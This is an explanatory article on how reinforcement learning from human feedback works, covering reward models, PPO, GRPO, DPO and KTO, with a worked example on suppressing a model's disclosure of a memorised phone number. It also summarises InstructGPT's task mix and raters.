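# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models: what it does for reasoning and for the protection of private information

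## What is RLHF, and where does it come in the making of a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. In the usual process for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then adjust the first model to make answers with high predicted approval more likely. RLHF comes late in the making of a model, after a much larger stage of training on ordinary text that gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world.

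People who explain RLHF often say that it helps a model apply its abilities to a given task and makes it reveal less private information. Both claims are about a change, so it helps to know what the model is like before RLHF.

### Pretraining and the base model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

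$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make this product as large as possible for the documents in the training set. Those documents come from the web, books and code, and often total 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. A model has to learn a great deal to predict so much text well, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) traces question answering, arithmetic and classification to this stage.

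The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a user who asks about the capital of Italy. The base model may well respond with more quiz questions, because those tend to follow a quiz question on the web. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a similar example using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced "George W. Bush" and then, as if the sentence opened a web page, went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

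In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They found that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, could summarise code or answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting to do so and often failed when given an ordinary request.

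The same objective also affects privacy because, in the extreme, the best way to predict the training text is to store it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered more than 600 verbatim passages of training text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses. In one case the model produced a person's full name with their postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These results showed that many researchers had been wrong to assume that large models don't store training text because they predict unseen text nearly as well. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

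A model has memorised a piece of its training data if it can reproduce it closely when given a suitable prompt. Carlini and colleagues call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if the model can produce it and it occurs in at most k training documents. Memorisation is more serious when k is small, so a phone number from a single page matters much more than a common spelling.

Memorising personal information does not in itself cause harm. The person with the fax number had put those details online deliberately, as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues borrow a view of privacy called "contextual integrity", on which the harm occurs when the details appear somewhere they do not belong. Personal information here means information about an identifiable person, and disclosure means its appearance in a model's output where it should not appear. Memorisation and disclosure can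 each happen without the other. A model may have memorised an address that it never produces in use, and it may disclose a diagnosis that a user typed in a minute earlier and that was never in its training data.

### What the later stages add

Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or collect prompts with good answers, and the developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but only on these examples. This makes the model answer a question, whereas a base model would continue the text of the question.

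*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that when a model is trained to imitate examples, the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. The objective also pushes the model to imitate all the examples, including the poor ones.

RLHF uses a different training signal, a number called the reward. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted to make high-reward actions more likely. In RLHF, the action is an answer, and the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible answers. Training requires far more answers than people could rate, so they rate a sample, and developers use the resulting preference data to train a reward model that scores the rest. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which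 discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model. Lambert stresses that, unlike SFT, RLHF applies its signal to the whole response rather than to each next token, and also gives the model evidence about which answers to avoid. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data, most often with a method called DPO.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgement with a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. RLVR needs no human raters, but it is restricted to tasks with checkable answers. The name dates from the Tülu 3 project of autumn 2024, which Lambert worked on. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model in 2025.

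The textbook order is pretraining, SFT, preference training, then RLVR. A few open projects publish a copy of the model after each stage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses such copies from Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 because testing whether post-training changed something requires the model from before it, which is not available for commercial models offered only through a company's interface. This matters for most of the evidence about RLHF, because a finished assistant's behaviour alone does not show which stage made it discreet or good at logic. OpenAI, for instance, says the alignment improvements in its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

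In practice, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, production systems rarely go through the pipeline in a single pass; developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. Post-training's share of computing has also grown. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5 per cent of the time used to pretrain its base model, and the scale of post-training has grown a good deal since.

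The term "human feedback" is also used more loosely now. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, keeps an RLHF stage to improve open-ended answers that no program can check, but its developers used an existing reward model and collected no new ratings. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many new projects do the same or use another AI's judgements. The distinction between RLHF and RLVR has also blurred. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), four of the five training runs took their reward from a model that graded answers against a rubric or an expert's answer, and one took it from hidden tests. None had an SFT stage or a KL penalty. Strictly, RLHF is reinforcement learning whose reward comes from human preference data, directly or through a reward model, so results from other kinds of reinforcement learning may not apply to it.

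### From video games to assistants

Researchers had studied learning from human ratings on small problems for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They reasoned that nobody can write down a good scoring rule for many of the things people want, such as a robot that scrambles an egg, but that people can often recognise good behaviour. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari video game and asked which was better. A network learned a reward that fitted these choices, the policy trained on that reward, and the raters then compared clips of its new behaviour. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

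Raters took three to five seconds to make each comparison. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games needed 5,500, and their results were less consistent. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do a backflip, which has no ready-made score, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. It helped that raters kept seeing new behaviour during training. When all the comparisons came at the beginning, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

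Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. This was partly because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5 per cent. In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

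Both settings were narrow. Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF to general assistants by training InstructGPT on the mixed requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. ChatGPT then brought the method to wide attention.

### What exactly are the two claims?

Claims that RLHF improves reasoning do not always distinguish more accurate answers from greater ability. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, a company explainer, credits the method with better factual accuracy, and cites OpenAI's research on GPT-4 for a doubling of accuracy on adversarial questions, which are written to trip a model up. But OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4's abilities in exams seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF.

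These statements are compatible if RLHF mostly affects how a model uses what it already has. Lambert calls this the elicitation view. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, because a good team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. For example, the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 on common benchmarks when its makers changed only the post-training. That gain came from post-training as a whole, and Lambert describes RLHF as mainly changing style, with a smaller gain in capability. He also thinks the elicitation view probably holds only for lighter post-training, now that the leading developers put so much computing into reinforcement learning.

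To test whether RLHF makes a model succeed more often at tasks it could already do in some form, it is enough to compare its performance on ordinary requests before and after RLHF. Testing the stronger claim, that RLHF lets a model do tasks it couldn't do before, requires a fairer comparison in which the base model gets well-chosen prompts and several attempts.

OpenAI reported that it had fine-tuned its models to reject requests that could violate a person's privacy. It listed this alongside removing personal information from the training data where feasible, automated tests, monitoring of users and restrictions in its terms. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, also count "privacy-aligned post-training" among the technical measures that work today. A model with this training should disclose personal information less often when someone asks for it, but its parameters may still contain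 the information.

That claim is also about training designed to protect privacy. Whether RLHF on general preferences has the same effect is much less clear. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) observe that people had assumed RLHF improves trustworthiness, including privacy, without testing this rigorously. If no rater ever compares an answer that reveals an address with one that withholds it, it is hard to see how the model would learn to withhold it.

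### Where the personal information sits

Personal information can reach a model through the pretraining text, the current conversation, or the feedback that developers collect for training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) similarly distinguishes between pretraining, later fine-tuning, and the text in the prompt.

The pretraining text contains details of people who may never have used a language model. Developers try to filter these out, but in its public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims only to reduce personal information, not to remove it all. That data includes text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The questions for this material are whether the model has memorised it and, if so, whether it will produce it.

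In a conversation, the model gets private information from the prompt rather than from memorised training data, as when a user mentions an illness, pastes in a colleague's email or connects the model to a mailbox. (Mireshghallah and Li treat documents that a system fetches as a separate kind of data, but these also reach the model as text to read.) The model needs this information to help the user, but it should also judge who may receive it and what it may be used for. *More RLHF, More Trust?* tests whether a model protects details that a user has just supplied and asked it to keep private, so we can infer little from its privacy results about whether a model will reveal addresses memorised from the web.

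Feedback turns conversations into training data. A thumbs-up is of little use to a developer without the exchange it refers to, and Mireshghallah and Li quote an OpenAI policy under which a rating may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. If the model memorises that conversation, one user's details could appear in an answer to another. This risk motivated *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had already filtered personal information out of all their training prompts to keep the models from learning customers' details.

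## How does a human rating become a change in the model?

A rater chooses the better of two answers. RLHF uses many thousands of these choices to adjust the model's parameters, usually through a reward model. The mathematics of this adjustment determines how far training can suppress an answer that raters dislike, such as one that contains a stranger's phone number.

### From comparisons to scores

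Raters disagree with one another, so a reward model predicts how likely each choice is. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative, and gives

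$$\Pr(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first. Equal scores give 50 per cent. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 82 per cent. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

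The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, which it computes at the last token of the answer. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, it is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The correction is also larger when the prediction is more wrong, because its strength is one minus the probability given to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the correction pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.18. If the rater chose B, it pushes them together with a strength of 0.82.

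Suppose 100 raters compare these two answers and 82 prefer A. The pushes then balance at a gap of 1.5, because 82 × 0.18 equals 18 × 0.82. So the gap reflects how divided the raters were, not how much each of them cared. It will be large if nearly everyone slightly prefers one greeting to another, and zero if raters split evenly on a serious matter. In Llama 2, Meta tried to account for strength of preference by requiring a bigger gap where raters had reported a stronger one, but Lambert notes that it dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

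If all 100 raters prefer A, no finite gap between the scores minimises the loss, and the scores keep moving apart as long as training continues. Partly for this reason, developers usually train on the preference data only once. Overlapping comparisons cause a related problem. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. According to Lambert, shuffling these pairs into the data made the reward model overfit, so Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

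### What the policy is trained to maximise

The policy π gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, gives it $\pi_0(y\mid x)$. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

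averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models have identical probabilities, and it grows when the policy often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of that change, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so a policy that moves far from those answers may get high scores for bad ones (reward overoptimisation). Second, without the penalty, the policy could end up giving one high-scoring answer every time. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when they use RLVR to train reasoning.

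To see how the two terms trade off, suppose a user asks for a private person's phone number, which the model has memorised. The starting model gives the number 60 per cent of the time, refuses 30 per cent of the time, and suggests a public contact route, such as an employer's switchboard, 10 per cent of the time. The reward model scores these answers −1, 0.5 and 1. The starting model's average reward is −0.35, and its KL divergence from itself is zero.

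### How PPO and GRPO raise the probability of good answers

Nobody can calculate the average reward exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Nor can developers simply trace the score back through the text to the parameters, because writing text involves a series of discrete choices between tokens. They use a policy gradient instead, which needs only a sample of answers and their scores. It rests on the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, where ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest:

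$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. For each sampled answer, the training program computes the parameter change that would make the answer more likely and multiplies it by the answer's score. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the update has a term for every token in the answer.

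Raw scores make this estimate very noisy. If all the scores were positive, the update would push every sampled answer upwards, including the worst. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, and call the result the advantage. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and an equal push on all answers cancels out. In the phone-number example, the average score is −0.35, so a refusal has an advantage of 0.85 and a disclosure has an advantage of −0.65.

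Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, gets its baseline from a value function. This is another large network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, so different tokens in one answer can receive different advantages. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in response to any one batch of answers. Developers commonly take between one and four steps on the same batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote those answers. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

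$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between its two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer that began the batch at 30 per cent gets no further push once it reaches 36 per cent. A token in a bad answer that began at 60 per cent gets no further push once it has fallen to 48 per cent. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the formula still corrects it in full. The limits apply afresh to each batch, so over thousands of batches a probability can still move a long way. It is the KL penalty that restrains the total change.

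PPO is expensive because it involves four large models: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value function. DeepSeek removed the last of these in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

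Suppose the starting model answers the phone-number request ten times, disclosing the number in six answers, refusing in three and suggesting a public route in one. The rewards have a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.81, so each disclosure gets an advantage of −0.80, each refusal +1.05 and the public route +1.67. GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to all of its tokens and then uses the same clipped formula as PPO. PPO usually deducts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

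If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but this reduces the weight of hard problems that the model solved only once, which may be the most useful ones.

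Learning from samples also makes rare failures hard to remove. Once the policy discloses the number only 5 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of groups of ten answers will contain no disclosure. At one disclosure in a thousand answers, 99 per cent of groups will contain none. Training on those groups can still lower the probability of disclosure, but only as a side effect of raising the probability of other answers. When a disclosure does appear, its advantage is strongly negative, so the correction is large but infrequent.

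Newer algorithms mostly change the clipping. In PPO and GRPO, a token whose probability has moved outside the limits may get no update, even if it is a rare token that begins an important step of reasoning. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) calculates one ratio for the whole answer, because the reward also applies to the whole answer. CISPO limits the weight that the ratio gives to each token's update but never drops the update. Both methods came from organisations training very large models in which the token-by-token ratios were unstable, and Lambert thinks they matter less for small models.

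### The best possible policy, and the phone number

PPO and GRPO approach the maximum of the objective in small steps, but the maximum itself has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is positive for every answer that the starting model can give, but it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper set of probabilities:

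$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

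At β = 0.5, the three weights in the phone-number example are 0.6 × $e^{-2}$ = 0.08 for giving the number, 0.3 × $e^{1}$ = 0.82 for refusing and 0.1 × $e^{2}$ = 0.74 for the public route. Dividing each by their total, 1.64, gives 5, 50 and 45 per cent. Other values of β give quite different policies:

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
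| Gives the number | −1 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Refuses | 0.5 | 30% | 42% | 50% | 29% |
| Suggests a public route | 1 | 10% | 18% | 45% | 71% |

At β = 2 the penalty is so strong that the model still gives out the number in two cases out of five. Although the public route has the higher reward, refusal is the most common answer at β = 0.5 because the starting model refused three times as often as it suggested a public route. A policy that always suggested the public route would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL penalty would be 1.15, for a total of −0.15, compared with the optimal policy's total of 0.25.

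The number $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward, so this kind of training makes a disclosure rarer but never impossible. At a disclosure probability of 5 per cent, a thousand such requests still produce about fifty disclosures if the product samples its answers from the model's probabilities. A single refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

A developer could reduce the fifty disclosures by lowering β. At β = 0.25, the thousand requests produce one or two. But β normally applies to every prompt in training, so lowering it would also let the policy move further from the starting model on recipes and essays, and the developer would be relying more on the reward model's scores for every prompt.

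The other way is to make the reward for disclosure more negative, which depends on how many raters prefer a refusal. In the example, a refusal scores 1.5 more than a disclosure, which is the gap a reward model learns when 82 per cent of raters prefer the refusal. If 97 per cent preferred it, the gap would be about 3.5 and the reward for disclosure about −3. At β = 0.5, the model would then disclose the number about once in a thousand requests, or about one-fiftieth as often as when 82 per cent prefer the refusal.

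By the same formula, the KL penalty limits how much RLHF can promote good answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a million times less often than another. For the two to become equally likely at β = 0.5, the rarer answer's reward must be higher by 0.5 × log(1,000,000), or about 6.9.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and a real policy spreads its probability over many wordings. The calculation applies to a given prompt only if the reward model scores the answers correctly. It might score them quite differently if the request is phrased unlike anything in the training data.

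### DPO: training without a separate reward model

The formula for the optimum links a reward to a policy, and Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it can be turned round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is a problem because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is too expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss produces a loss for the policy itself:

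$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ acts as an implied reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. In the phone-number example, the implied rewards at the optimum for β = 0.5 are −1.25 for giving the number, 0.25 for refusing and 0.75 for the public route. Each is 0.25 lower than the original reward, so the gaps between them are the same. Bradley–Terry uses only these gaps, so the implied rewards give the same preference probabilities as the original ones.

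Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step has more weight the more the implied rewards favor the rejected answer. At the start both implied rewards are zero, so the weight is 0.5. It falls to 0.18 when the chosen answer's implied reward is 1.5 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.82 when it is 1.5 lower. The reward model's training weights pairs in the same way. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weighting, the model could degenerate.

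In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, and did as well or better at summarising and at answering single messages. It is also much simpler, because the policy doesn't generate answers during training and there is no reward model or value function to run. The developer can also calculate the starting model's probabilities in advance and store them.

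The simplicity has drawbacks. DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models, so it gets no information about new mistakes that the policy starts to make during training. It also trains the policy directly on the text of the preference data, which matters for the privacy of anyone that text mentions. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which can widen while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. Lambert calls this preference displacement, and reports the suggestion that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. For instance, if the data only compares refusing with giving the number, some of that probability could go to giving a relative's number, which no rater has judged.

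DPO can also overfit. Most pairs carry a single label, so every preference looks unanimous in the data. β is meant to hold the policy near the starting model, but with labels like these, a larger gap always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, sets a finite target for the gap to prevent this.

In several comparisons, reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO and similar methods. Lambert accepts this result but says leading developers still use DPO widely because it lets them try new data quickly and the data usually matters more than the algorithm.

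### Learning from single ratings

Training on comparisons requires two answers to the same prompt, but users of a product mostly see one answer and occasionally press a button to say whether they liked it. The simplest way to use these ratings is to train a classifier that gives each answer a score $s$ and predicts that a user will call it good with probability $\sigma(s)$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$ for a good rating and $-\log(1-\sigma(s))$ for a bad one. A score of 1.5 predicts an 82 per cent chance of a good rating, with a loss of 0.20 if the rating is good and 1.70 if it is bad. These numbers are the same as in the comparison of A and B, but here the answer's score is compared with a fixed score of zero. The developer then uses the classifier as the reward model.

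In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with the heart emoji that chatbot users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1 per cent of answers received one, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples, 10 per cent of them with hearts, and trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would get one. They combined the classifier with two ordinary reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and trained the policy with a KL penalty, each time sampling four answers and learning from the best. In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version that gave them no weight, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

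The classifier also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. For private information, this could reverse the effect of training. Suppose users who ask for a phone number like getting it and dislike being refused, so that the two rewards swap, to 0.5 for giving the number and −1 for refusing. At β = 0.5, the optimal model then gives out the number 68 per cent of the time, more often than the starting model did. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, and they ended up relying on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

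Single ratings can also train the policy without a separate reward model. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use DPO's implied reward as the classifier's score. They prove that the classifier's loss on a good answer and a bad one always adds up to more than the DPO loss on the same two answers as a pair. With $a$ as the good answer's implied reward and $b$ as minus the bad answer's, this follows from

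$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-a}+e^{-b}+e^{-(a+b)}>1+e^{-(a+b)}$$

because the logarithm of the left-hand side is the classifier's total loss, and the logarithm of the right-hand side is the DPO loss. Reducing the first therefore lowers a ceiling on the second, even though no one has compared the two answers.

The proof assumes that the good and bad ratings come from the same mix of prompts, which probably isn't true in a real product. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of the thumbs-up will be on writing and most of the thumbs-down on code. Jung and colleagues correct for this by estimating how likely each prompt is to belong to the thumbs-up data and giving more weight to bad ratings on prompts where that likelihood is higher. The corrected method did well on three datasets, but the researchers made these from existing helpfulness scores by counting 5 as a thumbs-up and anything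 lower as a thumbs-down. Ratings from real users are likely to be less consistent.

The best-known method for single ratings is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on prospect theory. This is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes: they compare each outcome with a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. In KTO, the outcome is $\hat r=\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which is the implied reward without β, and the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss is

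$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\hat r-z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\hat r-z_0)) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The loss falls when a good answer rises above the reference point or a bad answer sinks below it. If the policy makes a good answer more probable by changing its behaviour broadly, the KL divergence rises too, and the reference point with it, which cancels the gain. The policy therefore has to learn what made that particular answer good.

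DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, but KTO's curve flattens in both directions, so an example far from the reference point has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps with noisy feedback, because a "good" answer that training has made very unlikely may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

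In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. However, most of this data consisted of comparisons that they had split into single ratings. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down data more closely, they kept only one answer per prompt and trained a Mistral model. Its answers beat the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for DPO with full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but this is still a good result because KTO had 72 per cent less data. The researchers recommend KTO for single ratings, especially when there are far more of one kind than the other, and suggest considering DPO when the data consists of clean, consistent comparisons. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference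 Optimization* (2025) has since extended KTO to language models that produce text by diffusion.

The developer uses the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to set how much good and bad ratings count. If there were one good rating for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would count each good rating 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. They found that giving good ratings slightly more total weight worked best on most benchmarks, but they suggest giving bad ratings more for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most. Protecting private information seems to be such a task.

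Changing the weights does not help if the ratings favour disclosure. When people disagree about two answers to the same prompt and the weights are equal, KTO makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that many theories of fairness would reject this rule. In the phone-number case, the majority would be people who wanted the number, and its owner would not be among the raters.

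## Which tasks are rated, by whom, and what does a thumbs-up say?

With the same mathematics, RLHF produces different models depending on who does the rating, because the reward model learns from what its raters noticed on the requests they happened to see. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022, is a good first case because Ouyang and colleagues published the mix of tasks, excerpts from the raters' instructions and a survey of the raters.

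### InstructGPT's tasks and raters

Most of the requests came from customers who were trying out early versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI could use what they typed for training. The researchers used at most about 200 requests from each customer and none from customers' finished products. They had to ask the raters to write the first requests, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

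The raters sorted the requests used for the reward model into ten categories. The examples below paraphrase fictional requests that OpenAI wrote to resemble real ones.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear that goes to the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
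| Chat | 8.4% | Carry on a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Score a text from 1 to 10 for sarcasm |
| Other | 3.5% | Look a word up on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

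Generation and brainstorming made up 57 per cent of the data. There was no category for mathematics or logic, and very little of the data was code. About 96 per cent was in English. Although the tasks were varied, the reward model learned mostly about writing.

The raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. The researchers also graded the candidates' own replies to delicate requests. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent (about four people) each, followed by American at 17 per cent.

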